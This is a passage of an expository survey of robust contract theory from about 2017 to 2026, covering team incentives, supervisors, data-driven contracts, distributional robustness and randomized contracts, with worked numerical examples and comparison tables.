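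The feature has a default value with a known probability and otherwise has an alternative value that only the engineer knows. The company can pay him a fixed bonus for a launch, a share of the feature's long-run value or both. If the feature proves harmful, his share of the loss is capped. Like the landlord in the sharecropping model, the company judges a contract by the fraction of its full-knowledge profit that the contract guarantees. Full knowledge here means knowing the alternative value.

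If the engineer bore his full share of any loss, the company could split the value in proportion to the testing costs, and he would test exactly the features worth testing. A cap on his losses can prevent this, because he gains from lucky launches without paying his full share for harmful ones.

When the default value is zero, which Liu and colleagues consider realistic in many settings, a launch bonus alone gives the best guarantee, even though it pays the same for a harmful feature as for a good one. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 100, the company launches any feature that measures above 196, and a test costs each side 24.5. The feature is equally likely to be worthless or to have the alternative value. If the alternative value is 196, the chance that the feature has this value and passes the test is 1/4, so testing breaks even, with an expected gain of 49 that equals the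 two sides' combined cost.

Giving the engineer half the value guarantees the company half of the possible profit, while a launch bonus of about 93 guarantees 71%. Under either contract, he just breaks even on a feature that is barely worth testing. For slightly better features, he receives half of the extra surplus under value sharing but only about 29% under the bonus, because his expected bonus rises only with the chance of a launch. He also has no reason to test features he knows to be worthless under the bonus contract. They pass 2.5% of the time, so he would expect about 2.3 in pay for a test that costs him 24.5.

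The bonus loses this advantage in some other cases. If the default value is moderately positive, sharing the value may be better. If the default value is high, testing can be worthwhile even when the alternative is disastrous, because the test will probably detect this. The best contract then depends on the cap on the engineer's losses. With a loose cap, value sharing is enough. With an intermediate cap, the company needs both a share and a bonus. With a tight cap, no combination guarantees her any positive fraction.

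These results compare only contracts made up of a bonus and a share, although Liu and colleagues find in simulations that more flexible contracts do little better. The company also has to know a lot about the feature's possible values. If the engineer's private knowledge could be almost any distribution of values, no such contract guarantees a positive fraction of the profit across all worthwhile tests. A guarantee is still possible if it covers only sufficiently profitable tests, and every contract that gives the best such guarantee combines a bonus with a share.

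## Contracts for teams whose joint possibilities are unknown, 2017 to 2026

A principal who hires several agents may not know how they can affect each other's work, whether by helping each other, taking credit for each other's results or getting in each other's way. *Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2017; final version 2022) extended Carroll's model to this problem.

In their model, each agent chooses an action at a private cost, and the actions together determine the probability of each outcome. An outcome may show what each agent produced or only what the team produced. The contract states what each agent receives for each outcome, and no agent's pay can be negative. The agents fully understand the game this creates, including every action available to each of them, but the principal knows only some of those actions. Dai and Toikka assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium,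 in which no agent can gain by changing only his own action. If there are several, the agents play the one the principal prefers.

The principal knows every possible outcome and its value, but she may not know every way the agents can produce those outcomes.

### Why competition between agents is risky

Suppose two salespeople can each sell 45 on average at a cost of 5, so together they match the running example. The principal offers a prize of 20 to whoever sells more, split equally if they tie. Each wins half the time and expects 10 − 5 = 5, while the principal expects to keep 70.

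Suppose each agent also has a free action that the principal doesn't know about, such as sabotaging the other's sales. If only one uses it, he is certain to win. If both use it, neither sells anything and they split the prize.

The two agents can't both stick to the known actions in equilibrium, because at least one would expect no more than 10 from the prize and could get the full 20 by sabotaging the other. If one might sabotage, the other does best to sabotage too, since he then gets at least half the prize instead of risking getting nothing. Mutual sabotage is therefore the only equilibrium, and the principal pays 20 for no sales. Edward Lazear pointed out in 1989 that contests of this kind encourage sabotage.

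Ordinary commissions have a similar weakness. Suppose each of two salespeople receives a third of his own sales, which leaves him 10 after his costs if both work. Each can also poach the other's customers at no cost. If only one poaches, he sells 40 and earns 13.3, while the other sells nothing. If both poach, they sell almost nothing, but each still does better than by working, which would bring him costs and no sales. Both therefore poach, and the principal's profit is close to zero. If each instead received a sixth of the team's total sales, he would still expect 15 in pay from working, or 10 after costs, but poaching alone would bring him only 6.7.

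### Aligning the agents' interests

Dai and Toikka say that a contract aligns the agents' interests if everyone's pay depends on the same score for the team's performance:

wᵢ(y) = mᵢ + dᵢ × t(y), with dᵢ ≥ 0.

Here t(y) is the score for outcome y, and mᵢ and dᵢ are constants for agent i. Each agent's pay rises linearly with the others' pay, except that some agents may receive a flat wage. Equivalently, no two agents ever have opposite preferences between two probability distributions over outcomes.

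They prove that a contract without this property guarantees the principal no more than paying nothing does. Whenever two agents rank outcomes differently, Nature can give them actions that benefit one at the other's expense. If the conflict is milder than in a tournament, this may take a long series of actions, each attractive given what the other agent is doing, that ends with output close to its worst level. Under mild conditions, for example if every productive combination of known actions is costly to at least one agent, the principal's guarantee is zero or less.

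The score may depend on individual results, but it must affect everyone's pay in the same direction. Team pay can therefore be best even when the principal can measure each person's output perfectly.

Agents' pay can move together without being linear in output, because the score it depends on could be any function of the outcome. In a partnership, however, the agents divide the whole output among themselves, so if their pay moves together, each must receive a fixed share. Profit-sharing therefore gives a partnership its best guarantee of total surplus.

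An outside owner keeps whatever she doesn't pay the team, so she also has to choose how total pay varies with output. Dai and Toikka hold each agent's fraction of total pay constant and apply Carroll's support-line argument to the total. The best contract again gives each agent a fixed share of output.

They acknowledge that not all real teams have linear contracts. They see robustness as one of several considerations, and one that pushes contracts toward aligning agents' interests when it is strong enough. Alignment may also encourage agents to use unexpected opportunities to help each other, a benefit their analysis leaves out.

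### The cost of free riding

Suppose two partners produce 90 on average if both work and nothing otherwise, and working costs each of them 5. If they split the output equally, each expects 45 − 5 = 40 from working. One partner would switch to a free action that left expected output slightly above 80, because half of that is more than 40. He saves 5, but output falls by almost 10, and the other partner bears half the loss. If the other partner then has a free action that reduces output by almost another 10, he will also switch, and the surplus will be about 70 instead of 80.

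As in the one-agent model, an agent with share αᵢ will sacrifice up to cᵢ/αᵢ of output to avoid a cost of cᵢ. For any combination of actions a, Dai and Toikka define

P(a) = expected output − Σ cᵢ/αᵢ.

When one agent changes his action, his payoff changes by αᵢ times the change in P. No agent can therefore gain by moving away from the combination of actions with the highest P, so that combination is an equilibrium. Unknown actions can raise the highest value of P but never lower it. In the example, P is 90 − 10 − 10 = 70 when both partners work, so there is always an equilibrium with a surplus of at least 70.

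The formula inflates each agent's cost by dividing it by his share. A single agent who keeps all the output has a share of 1, so his cost is not inflated, but partners can't all have a share of 1. Their total inflated cost is lowest, at (Σ√cᵢ)², when their shares are proportional to the square roots of their costs. If two partners' costs were 9 and 1, the best shares would be 3/4 and 1/4, the total inflated cost would be 12 + 4 = 16, and the guaranteed surplus would be 74.

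A partnership can guarantee itself a positive surplus, and an outside owner a positive profit, only if some known combination of actions has an expected output above its inflated cost, (Σ√cᵢ)². Peng and Tang express the owner's best guarantee as the highest value of (√E[y] − Σ√cᵢ)² among the known combinations. The table shows the results for a team that splits a cost of 10 equally and needs every member's work to produce 90.

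| Number of agents | Inflated cost | Surplus guaranteed to a partnership | Owner's best total share for the team | Profit guaranteed to an owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80 | 0.33 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 70 | 0.47 | 25 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.67 | 10 |
| 9 | 90 | 0 | none helps | 0 |

The surplus from working is 80 in every row. With nine agents, each loses so little pay by shirking that no division of the output guarantees anything. Dai and Toikka conclude that only sufficiently profitable teams are worth forming.

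### Agents who can't affect each other's work

Sabotage and poaching are impossible if the agents work on separate tasks. *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents* (Kambhampati, 2024) studies a principal who sees each agent's output and knows that no agent can affect another's and that luck on one task is unrelated to luck on the others. The textbook advice (Holmström, 1979) is to base an agent's pay only on signals that carry information about his own action. His colleagues' results carry none here, so by this advice his pay should depend only on his own output.

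Kambhampati proves that the principal can get a better guarantee by linking the agents' pay. Suppose two agents have the same set of actions, including a known action that always produces 90 at a cost of 10, and each agent's task yields either 90 or nothing. The best individual contract pays 30 for a success and guarantees the principal 40 per agent, as in the running example. In the worst case, both agents take a free action that succeeds slightly more than 2/3 of the time, and the principal pays each of them 20 on average.

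She could instead pay each agent 30 only if both succeed. An agent whose colleague always succeeds has the same incentives as before, so the same free action would tempt him. But if both agents take it, both succeed only 4/9 of the time, and the principal's expected payment falls from 20 to 13.3 per agent.

The joint bonus also encourages free riding, which offsets part of this gain. When one agent becomes less reliable, the other's success is less likely to earn the bonus, so he is willing to become less reliable too. In the worst case, the agents have a long series of unknown actions, each slightly cheaper and less productive than the last. This reduces each agent's chance of success to about 58% and the principal's guarantee to about 42.

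A larger bonus gives a better guarantee. Suppose each agent receives 36 if both succeed and nothing otherwise. If his colleague succeeds with probability p, an agent's own success is worth 36p to him, so he will accept a drop of 1/(36p) in his probability of success to save one unit of cost. If both agents do this together, p² falls by 2/36 for each unit that each saves. Once each has saved all 10 units, p² is 1 − 20/36 = 4/9, so each succeeds 2/3 of the time. Worst-case output is the same as under the individual contract, but the principal pays each agent only 16 on average, so her guarantee rises to 44.

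A linear contract can't achieve this. An agent paid a share of his own output plus a share of his colleague's can't influence the second share, so the principal would be better off without it. The agent's reward for his own success has to depend on whether his colleague succeeds. Paying more when the colleague fails doesn't help, because the principal's payments would then be highest when both agents were shirking.

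Kambhampati shows that when there are two agents with identical sets of actions and two output levels, the best contract that treats both agents alike always rewards joint success. For more general cases, he proposes a contract that pays each agent a share of their own output, with the share rising as their colleagues' average output rises. With suitable parameters, this contract beats every individual contract for any number of agents and output levels, even if the agents have different actions.

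The principal can rely on the guarantee of 44 only if she is sure that the agents are independent. If they can affect each other's output, Dai and Toikka's formula implies that the joint bonus of 36 guarantees her only 24 per agent. That is still close to the 25 she would get from the best linear contract based on total output. The individual contract would guarantee her nothing.

Some firms link the pay of people who work separately. Kambhampati cites a study by Rees, Zax and Herries of 3,795 salespeople at one company, who worked alone. For 3,287 of them, incentive pay depended on both individual and group sales, weighted 70% and 30%. The formula was nonlinear, as the theory suggests, but nobody has shown that its exact form is optimal in the model. In an earlier version of the paper, *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024), Kambhampati suggests that managers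 might worry that salespeople would discover easier but less effective tactics and share them.

### One agent with several principals

Marku, Ocampo and Tondji (2024), in *Robust contracts in common agency*, consider the reverse case, in which several investors hire the same manager. Each investor owns one project and knows only some of the actions the manager can take. The 2022 working paper shows that each investor can get her best guarantee by tying her profit linearly to the manager's total pay from all of them. When all the investors do this, everyone receives a share of the projects' combined output, and the manager has no reason to favour one project over another.

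The investors tend to leave the manager too small a share because each ignores the loss to the others when she takes more for herself. Suppose two investors both know of one action, with a combined expected output of 90 and a cost of 10. If they acted together, they would give the manager a third of the output and guarantee themselves 40. If they act separately and take equal shares, the manager gets about 27%, and their guarantees add up to about 38.

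This comparison depends on the form of limited liability. In the example, one investor can take money from the manager as long as the other pays him enough to cover it. If instead no investor's payment can be negative, each has to pay a fee for her share of the other project, and the manager's share is then higher when the investors compete than when they cooperate. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* extends its model, in which only average results are known, to teams and to several principals.

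### Which equilibrium the agents play

A single agent picks his best action, but a team may have several equilibria. Under the joint bonus of 36, for example, both agents might do nothing, because neither could earn the bonus by working alone. The guarantee of 44 assumes that they avoid this equilibrium.

The assumption is reasonable if the agents can talk to each other, because both do better when both work. Dai and Toikka report essentially the same results if the agents play the worst equilibrium for the principal, as long as no other equilibrium is better for every agent. Kambhampati's general contract also pays each agent something for succeeding alone. With suitable numbers, it guarantees the principal at least as much as the best individual contract, even if the agents behave in the worst way for her that is consistent with their rationality.

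The choice of equilibrium matters even more if the principal can ask the agents what they can do. A menu of contracts doesn't help her with a single agent, but she can ask each of several agents to report the whole technology. She uses the best contract for the reported technology if the reports agree, and pays everyone nothing if they differ. An agent who expects the others to tell the truth then has no reason to lie. If the agents always play the equilibrium that the principal prefers, she learns the true technology at no cost.

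Agreeing on a lie can also be an equilibrium, since any agent who reported something different would get nothing. The agents might all exaggerate their costs to get a more generous contract. Dai and Toikka note that the easy solution would be ruled out by a stricter standard that did not let the principal count on her preferred equilibrium, but they leave that harder problem open.

Both papers therefore assume that contracts depend only on output. Dai and Toikka give the example of an airline with many cabin crews, whose members change often and whose flights present different problems. Each crew may understand its own situation, but explaining it to the airline every time could be impractical. Kambhampati similarly argues that the principal shouldn't have to change a robust contract whenever the agents' circumstances change.

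## When the best contract stops being linear, 2019 to 2026

Paying a fixed share of output gives the principal the best guarantee with a single agent, and with a team whose members might affect each other's work. Starting with a 2019 draft, Walton and Carroll looked for what such models have in common. They replace the agent with a counterparty, which could be one person or a whole firm, and describe it only by how it might respond to each contract. For a contract w, the set Φ(w) contains every probability distribution over output that the principal thinks might result. Her guarantee is her lowest expected profit over that set.

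Their first condition, Richness, underlies the earlier comparison of a bonus with a fixed share. It requires that if a distribution F is in Φ(w), then so is any distribution with the same expected output and at least as much expected pay. A buyer who pays a bonus at 100 and thinks a supplier might produce exactly 50 must also allow for an equal chance that the supplier produces 100 or nothing.

Under responsiveness, if a new contract w′ pays at least as much as w, on average, for every distribution in Φ(w), and no more than w for a distribution F outside Φ(w), then F is also outside Φ(w′). For example, a supplier that would never deliver a faulty batch under its current contract will not start to do so if the buyer pays more for good batches.

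Together, the two conditions imply that some linear contract is at least as good as any other contract. In the discussion of Carroll's theorem, the principal paid a bonus of 60 for an output of at least 100. In the worst case, the agent had a one-in-three chance of producing 100, so he received an average of 20 for an average output of 33.3, or 3/5 of output. No other possible response pays him a larger fraction. A linear contract that gives him 3/5 of output therefore pays him at least as much as the bonus did for every response that was possible under the bonus.

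A smaller chance of 100 was not possible under the bonus, and it pays the same under both contracts, so by Responsiveness it is not possible under the share either. Since a share pays equally for all distributions with the same average, Richness rules out every response that averages less than 33.3. The principal keeps 2/5 of at least 33.3, so her guarantee is at least the 13.3 she had under the bonus. The argument does not use an agent's costs or payoffs, so it applies to any organisation that meets the two conditions.

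Responsiveness alone does not guarantee that the best contract is linear. The textbook model with known actions satisfies it, yet the salesperson's best contract in that model paid only at an output of 7. With a weaker form of Richness, Walton and Carroll get concave contracts, under which the pay for each extra unit of output never rises as output grows.

They also prove that Responsiveness is necessary in a limited sense. Suppose a supplier can deliver several kinds of goods, and its behaviour depends on the payment for each kind but not on what the goods are worth to the buyer. If that behaviour violates Responsiveness, then for some values of the goods, a nonlinear contract guarantees the buyer strictly more than any contract that pays in proportion to value. The proof uses a stronger form of Richness and excludes violations that involve contracts no buyer would choose, because she could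 always do better by scaling every payment by the same factor.

### Hiring through a supervisor

Walton and Carroll apply these conditions to a principal who has to work through a supervisor. The principal pays the supervisor according to output, and the supervisor writes her own contract with the agent, who does all the work. The principal knows only some of the actions available to the agent. Whether a linear contract is best for the principal depends on what the supervisor knows.

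If the supervisor knows the agent's whole technology, a linear contract is still best, but the principal's guarantee is much lower because actions unknown to the principal make it more expensive for the supervisor to motivate the agent. For example, suppose the supervisor receives half of output, and the agent's known action always produces 90 at a cost of 10. The agent also has a free action, unknown to the principal, that produces 90 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. To get him to take the known action, the supervisor must pay him 25 for an output of 90, which leaves her 20. If she pays him nothing, he takes the free action and she expects 27. She therefore pays him nothing, and the principal also expects 27 instead of 45. If the supervisor did the work herself, she would choose the known action, which would be worth 35 to her after its cost.

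The supervisor may instead know more than the principal without knowing everything, and choose the contract with her own best guarantee. A linear contract is again best for the principal. With one known action, the best share is the cube root of c/E[y], rather than the square root as in Carroll's formula, or about 0.48 in the running example. The supervisor would receive 43.3 from the known action, but she can guarantee herself only 11.7 of that after allowing for actions she doesn't know about. If she discovers a free action with an expected output of 24.3, she can get the same 11.7 from it without paying the agent.

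| Who hires the agent | Principal's best share to give away | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The principal | 0.33 | 40 |
| A fully informed supervisor | 0.42 | 19.2 |
| A partly informed supervisor | 0.48 | 12.6 |

The result fails when the supervisor knows exactly as much as the principal. In Walton and Carroll's example, the agent can produce 75 at a cost of 32, produce 105 at a cost of 50, or do nothing. The principal's best linear contract gives the supervisor 2/3 of output, which is 50 if the agent produces 75 and 70 if he produces 105. The supervisor then applies Carroll's formula to these amounts. Since √50 − √32 is larger than √70 − √50, she bases her contract on the action that produces 75 and passes on 80% of her pay. The agent nets 8 from this known action, and would net the same from a free action with an expected output of 15. The principal keeps a third of output, so she is guaranteed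 only 5.

If the principal instead pays the supervisor 70 for an output of 105 and nothing for any other output, the supervisor has to base her contract with the agent on an output of 105. She passes on about 85% of her pay to the agent. The agent will accept a free gamble only if it gives him at least a 15.5% chance of producing 105, so the principal's guarantee rises to about 5.42.

This example violates Responsiveness. A gamble with a 15% chance of 105 is not a possible response to the nonlinear contract. It becomes possible under the 2/3 share, even though that contract pays the same for the gamble and more for an output of 75. Paying for 75 leads the supervisor to aim lower, so she gives the agent a weaker incentive.

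The nonlinear contract raises the guarantee by only 8%, and it requires the principal to know exactly what the supervisor knows. If the supervisor might know of even one more action, a linear contract is best again. The example also requires real supervisors to plan for the worst case, whereas the principal can use the worst case simply as a standard for comparing contracts.

### When results can only be so bad

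Linear contracts remain optimal under Carroll's lower bound on the agent's costs. That bound depends only on average output, so the agent can still choose how output varies around the average, and Richness holds. Linear contracts can stop being optimal when the principal knows something about the distribution itself. For example, Kambhampati shows that no affine contract is optimal if the principal knows that agents work independently.

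Antić (2021), in *Contracting with Unknown Technologies*, studies an investor who knows one technology that the entrepreneur has and the worst possible distribution of profit. Any other technology must be at least as likely as this distribution to exceed any given profit level. Antić looks for the contract that is best for the entrepreneur, given his true technology, among those that guarantee the investor a required return.

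In Antić's example, with amounts scaled up, profit is 0, 240 or 480. The entrepreneur chooses effort e between 0 and 1, and the chance of 240 is then 2e/3 and the chance of 480 is e²/3. Effort costs him 240e², and the investor requires an expected return of 10. The table gives the best contract when the entrepreneur has only this technology.

| What the investor can rule out | Best contract for the investor's money | Effort | Entrepreneur's expected payoff |
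|---|---|---|---|
| Every other technology | She receives 16 from a profit of 240 and nothing from 480 | 0.93 | 70 |
| A chance of zero profit above 5/6 | Debt: she receives 60 from any positive profit | 0.6 | 36 |
| Nothing | Equity: she receives 25% of profit | 0.5 | 30 |

The contract in the top row gives the entrepreneur the strongest incentive to aim for 480, but the investor would get nothing from a better technology that always reached 480. Antić proves that, whatever the floor, the investor gains nothing from a contract under which her payment falls as profit rises. Innes had to rule out such contracts by assumption, but here the result follows from the investor's uncertainty.

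Debt with a face value of 60 works in the middle row because the floor ensures that profit is positive at least a sixth of the time, which guarantees the principal the required 10. Without the floor, the same debt would guarantee her only about 5, because the entrepreneur could choose a free gamble with an 8.6% chance of 480. Under this contract, that gamble is worth 36 to the entrepreneur, the same as the known technology. The floor rules out the gamble because its chance of a positive profit is less than a sixth.

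Equity protects the investor from such gambles, but the entrepreneur has less reason to work because he gives up a quarter of every extra dollar. When the floor already protects the investor, the contract can be designed to encourage effort, and debt does this well because the entrepreneur keeps everything above the repayment. Antić shows more generally that debt is best when the floor coincides with the known technology, equity is best when there is no floor, and a mixture can be best in between. The debt result, unlike the equity result, also requires that more effort always makes higher profits relatively more likely. Debt was also the best contract in the search model of Durandard and colleagues, but there it kept the agent from stopping too early.

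### Learning from past contracts

In all these models the principal knows the cost of at least one action. Real employers rarely do, but they often have records of how people responded to earlier pay schemes. *Data-Driven Contract Design* (Burkett and Rosenthal, 2024) and *Robust Contracts* (Antic and Georgiadis, 2022), written at about the same time, study how a principal should use such records. The principal knows the distribution of output under each past contract, but not what any action costs or what else the agent could do. She considers every technology consistent with the records.

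Suppose agents with a share of 1/3 have produced 90 on average. If the principal keeps this contract, she can count on 60. The same share guaranteed only 40 in Carroll's model. The guarantee is higher here because the principal can tell from the records which action the agent prefers.

The records show very little about how the agent would respond to any other contract. He earns 30 on average, so his cost could be anywhere from 0 to 30. If the principal offers less for the same work and his cost is 30, he will stop working. If she offers more, he may do what he did before. If she keeps his average pay at 30 and changes only the shape of the contract, the new contract will pay more than the old one at some output, and he might switch to an action that costs him nothing and has a small chance of producing that output. Antic and Georgiadis prove that a principal with records of only one contract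 should therefore keep it, whatever its shape.

A linear contract becomes best again if the principal knows that the agent's cost is low. If the cost is at most 1, a share of about 0.105 guarantees her 72. In this example, a change is worthwhile only if the cost is below about 3.

A principal with records of two contracts can use them to design a third that is better than both. Suppose plan A pays 20 for any output of at least 60, and agents always produce 60 under it. Plan B pays 50 for reaching 60 and another 2 for reaching 100, and agents always produce 100 under it. The principal's profit is 40 under plan A and 48 under plan B. Plan B is expensive, but the records from it show that raising output from 60 to 100 costs an agent at most 2.

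Adding the extra 2 to plan A would guarantee the principal nothing, because the known actions might be worth almost nothing to the agent at that rate of pay, and he could then prefer an action with a small chance of producing 100. The best contract pays the agent what plan A pays plus about 16% of the principal's profit under plan A. He gets 26.3 for an output of 60 and 32.6 for an output of 100, and the contract guarantees the principal 56.7. Burkett and Rosenthal call this an equity bonus contract. They prove that the best contract is always either a past contract or a mixture of past contracts with a share of profit added.

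The calculation compares the agent's choices. When he chooses one action over another under a given contract, the chosen action's extra cost can't exceed its extra pay. Burkett and Rosenthal chain these comparisons to get the tightest limits on costs that the records allow. If the pay differences along a chain that returns to its starting action add up to less than zero, no set of costs can explain the records. Burkett and Rosenthal also show that the guarantees stay the same if the records come from a population of agents who differ in ways the principal can't see.

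If both past contracts are linear, the principal should keep the more profitable one. Records of nonlinear contracts can therefore be more useful to her, even though those contracts may be bad ones.

Antic and Georgiadis tested the method on an experiment by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, in which online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes. Workers with no performance pay averaged 1,521 points. Those who earned 10 cents per 100 points averaged 2,175, and those who earned 80 cents for reaching 2,000 points averaged 2,188. Antic and Georgiadis treated every possible combination of the experiment's seven pay schemes as the principal's records, and tried many values for what a point was worth to her. In every case, the most profitable scheme in the records had the best guarantee.

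Antic and Georgiadis suggest that this could explain why firms rarely experiment with pay, and why similar firms keep very different pay schemes. A sales quota might survive only because the firm has seen how people respond to it. But the same caution would have stopped the drug company studied by Kishore and colleagues from replacing its quota bonuses with commissions, although sales rose after the change. The method also assumes that agents will keep behaving as they have, and it ignores sampling error. Antic and Georgiadis conjecture that allowing for sampling error would make new contracts more attractive.

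### Knowing the averages but not the odds

In other models the principal knows every action and its cost but not how likely each output is. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* assumes she knows the average output of each action but nothing else about the output distribution. The agent knows the distribution and responds to it. Linear contracts are again optimal.

With a single task, no contract guarantees the principal more than the best linear one. Suppose output lies between 0 and 180, and she offers the bonus of 60 for an output of at least 100. For all she knows, every level of effort produces either 0 or 180, and only the chances differ. The bonus would then pay the same as a share of 1/3, and the agent would respond the same way. A share gives her the same profit whatever the distribution, so the bonus cannot guarantee her more. The same argument works for any contract that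 pays nothing for zero output. The share to compare it with is the one that makes the same payments at the lowest and highest outputs. A positive payment for zero output only adds to her costs.

The best share differs from the one in Carroll's theorem, however, because the principal in this model is sure the agent has no unknown actions. In the running example, the best share is the benchmark share of 1/9.

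The paper extends the result to several tasks, where the best contract pays a fixed rate for each. For each level of effort, the proof uses the distribution that would pay the agent most under the original contract, because two extreme outcomes are no longer enough. It then selects the effort at which this highest pay exceeds his cost by the most. A flat surface that touches the highest-pay surface at that effort, and never goes below it, defines an affine contract. This contract leads the agent to choose that effort, and under a suitable distribution it pays him the same as the original.

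Rosenthal assumes the principal has similar knowledge but finds that the best contract is sometimes nonlinear. In the example described earlier, paying the agent everything above 80 left the principal 80, while the best linear contract, a 3/8 share, left her 75. She was certain of the odds and unsure only of what the agent believed.

The nonlinear contract is better only because the principal trusts her own beliefs. If she had to doubt them too, she would need to allow for output that is always either 0 or 160. Paying the agent everything above 80 would then be the same as giving him half. He would choose high effort, which produces 120 on average, and she would keep 60, whereas giving him the 3/8 share would still leave her 75.

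The best contract also depends on the costs of effort. If medium effort costs 8 instead of 5, a share of 3/10 is enough to get high effort whatever the agent believes. This leaves the principal 84, more than any other contract does. Rosenthal points out that linear pay has a different purpose here than in Carroll's model, where it keeps the agent from choosing gambles that suit only him. Rosenthal's agent chooses only effort, and output may be just a signal of it. The best pay can even fall as output rises, as when a sports league fines players for breaking the rules.

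The agent may also be unsure how likely each output is. In Dumav and Khan's model, both parties know the actions but think each action's output could follow any of a range of distributions. The agent's range lies within the principal's, and each party judges a contract by its own worst case. Under a nonlinear contract, these worst cases can differ. Suppose an action produces 90 on average, and the contract pays the agent 60 if output is at least 100. The agent's worst case is that output is always 90, so he earns nothing. The principal's worst case is that output is exactly 100 with 90% probability and otherwise nothing, so she pays 54 on average. If the agent instead receives a fixed share of output, the worst case for both is the lowest average output.

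The best share is the square root of the ratio of the action's cost to its lowest possible expected output. If the cost is 10, the share is 1/3 when the expected output is certain to be 90, and 1/2 when it could be anywhere between 40 and 90. Greater uncertainty about the results of every action therefore raises the agent's share.

*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* has a stronger result for teams whose members don't know the odds and want to avoid that uncertainty. If any member's contract is not affine, the only ex-post robust equilibrium in the model is one in which nobody works.

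The argument for linear pay may fail if the principal knows more than the agent, as when an experienced employer hires a beginner. Dumav and Khan explain that the principal then can't work out a lower bound on how much the agent values a contract. They mention a 2011 model by Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon for such a case, in which the proposed contract is a flat payment plus a bonus.

The table compares the models in this section with Carroll's.

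| Model | What the principal knows | What she doesn't know | Best contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll's theorem | Some actions and their costs | Any other actions | Fixed share |
| Supervisor who may know more than the principal | Some of the agent's actions | Other actions and what the supervisor knows | Fixed share |
| Supervisor who knows only what the principal knows | Some actions, and exactly what the supervisor knows | Other actions | Sometimes nonlinear |
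| Antić | One technology and a floor on results | Other technologies above the floor | Debt, equity or a mixture, depending on the floor |
| Burkett and Rosenthal; Antic and Georgiadis | Responses to past contracts | Costs and other actions | A past contract, or a mixture of past contracts plus a share of profit |
| *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* | Costs and average results | The distribution of results | Fixed share, or a fixed rate for each task |
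| Rosenthal | Costs, average results and her own odds | The agent's beliefs about the odds | Linear, sometimes with a floor of zero on pay |
| Dumav and Khan | Actions, their costs and a range of odds for each | The true odds, and how much the agent knows about them | Fixed share |

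## Choosing the contract at random, 2020 to 2025

Carroll's theorem covers only contracts that the principal chooses without randomizing. In the same 2015 paper, he suggested that she could raise her guarantee by choosing the contract at random, but he left open what the best lottery would be. He had reason to expect a gain because, in the running example, no single technology limits her payoff to 40 under every contract she could offer.

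In a lottery, the principal draws a contract and shows it to the agent, who then picks his action. Nature has to fix the technology before the draw, so it can't tailor the technology to each contract. The unknown action that hurts the principal most under one share may do less harm under another.

### Mixing two shares

Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proved that a lottery over contracts strictly helps the principal whenever the best single contract gives the agent a positive share. The principal tosses a coin to choose between that share and a slightly smaller one.

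In the running example, suppose the principal tosses a fair coin to choose between shares of 1/3 and 1/4. Alone, a share of 1/3 guarantees her 40, and its worst case is a free action with expected output just above 60. A share of 1/4 guarantees only 37.5, and its worst case is a free action with expected output just above 50. These worst cases cannot both occur, because an agent who has both actions will take the more productive one under either share, since it pays him more. The principal then gets about 40 under the larger share and 45 under the smaller one, for an average of about 42.5.

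Nature could leave out the more productive free action. The agent would then produce about 50 under the smaller share but take the known action under the larger one, so the principal would get 37.5 or 60, an average of 48.75. No other choice by Nature brings her average below 42.5, so the coin toss guarantees 42.5. Worst-case output is the same as under a fixed share of 1/3, but she pays less for it half the time.

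Von Neumann's minimax theorem suggests that a gain should exist, but its standard extensions require conditions, such as continuity, that are hard to establish when one player chooses a set of actions. Kambhampati therefore constructed this lottery directly. The result also holds for risk-averse agents, but it depends on limited liability, since a principal who could sell the project to the agent would already get the whole known surplus.

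### The best lottery

Peng and Tang found the best lottery at about the same time as Kambhampati, Juuso Toikka and Rakesh Vohra, and the two groups merged their papers in 2025. Kambhampati and colleagues give the principal's best guarantee as the maximum over α of

U₀(α) / (−ln(1 − α)),

where U₀(α) is the agent's best payoff from the known actions under a share α. Let α\* be the share at which this reaches its maximum. If α\* is positive, the principal draws a share between 0 and α\*, and the probability that it is no larger than α is

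ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − α\*).

In the running example, U₀(α) is 90α − 10, α\* is about 0.43 and the guarantee is about 51. The average share is 0.24, though about 28% of draws exceed 1/3.

The logarithm comes from the way the agent's payoff grows with his share. Each extra percentage point raises his payoff by about 1% of his expected output at that share. If he can do nothing at no cost, his payoff is zero when his share is zero, so the increases from there to α\* add up to his payoff at α\*. That payoff is at least U₀(α\*), which sets a lower bound on the sum of his expected output over those shares.

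The principal draws the agent's share of output, α, with a likelihood proportional to 1/(1 − α), and keeps the remaining 1 − α. These two factors cancel, so her expected profit is a fixed multiple of the agent's payoff at the top share. In the running example, the multiple is about 1.76 and the known action gives the agent 28.9 at the top share, so her expected profit is 51.

An unknown action can lower output at some shares only if it raises output at others. For example, if the agent has a free action with an expected output of 60, the agent takes it at shares below 1/3 and the known action at higher shares, and the principal still gets 51 on average.

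If the agent has no unknown actions, the lottery also gives the principal only 51, because about a fifth of the draws give the agent less than 1/9 of output, and he then does nothing. A fixed share of 1/3 would have left her 60 and the agent 20. The lottery leaves him about 12 on average, so in this case both are worse off with the lottery.

The draw must happen before the agent acts. If he chose an action first, only the average share would matter to him, and a share of 0.24 guarantees the principal about 36.

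The principal can get most of the benefit without a continuous range of shares. In a draft from June 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues solved the problem for evenly spaced shares. If she uses only multiples of 10%, she should choose among 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% with probabilities of about 0.20, 0.23, 0.26 and 0.31, which guarantees her 47.7. Whole percentages raise the guarantee to as much as 50.7, but no evenly spaced set of shares fully reaches the optimum.

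The gain depends heavily on the cost of the known action. The table keeps its expected output at 90 and varies the cost.

| Cost of the known action | Best single share | Guarantee | Highest share in the best lottery | Guarantee of the lottery | Ratio of the two guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 72.0 | 0.15 | 76.9 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 40 | 0.43 | 51.1 | 1.28 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 10 | 0.78 | 19.9 | 1.99 |
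| 80 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 2.1 | 7.1 |

As the cost approaches 90, the ratio grows without limit, although both guarantees shrink toward zero.

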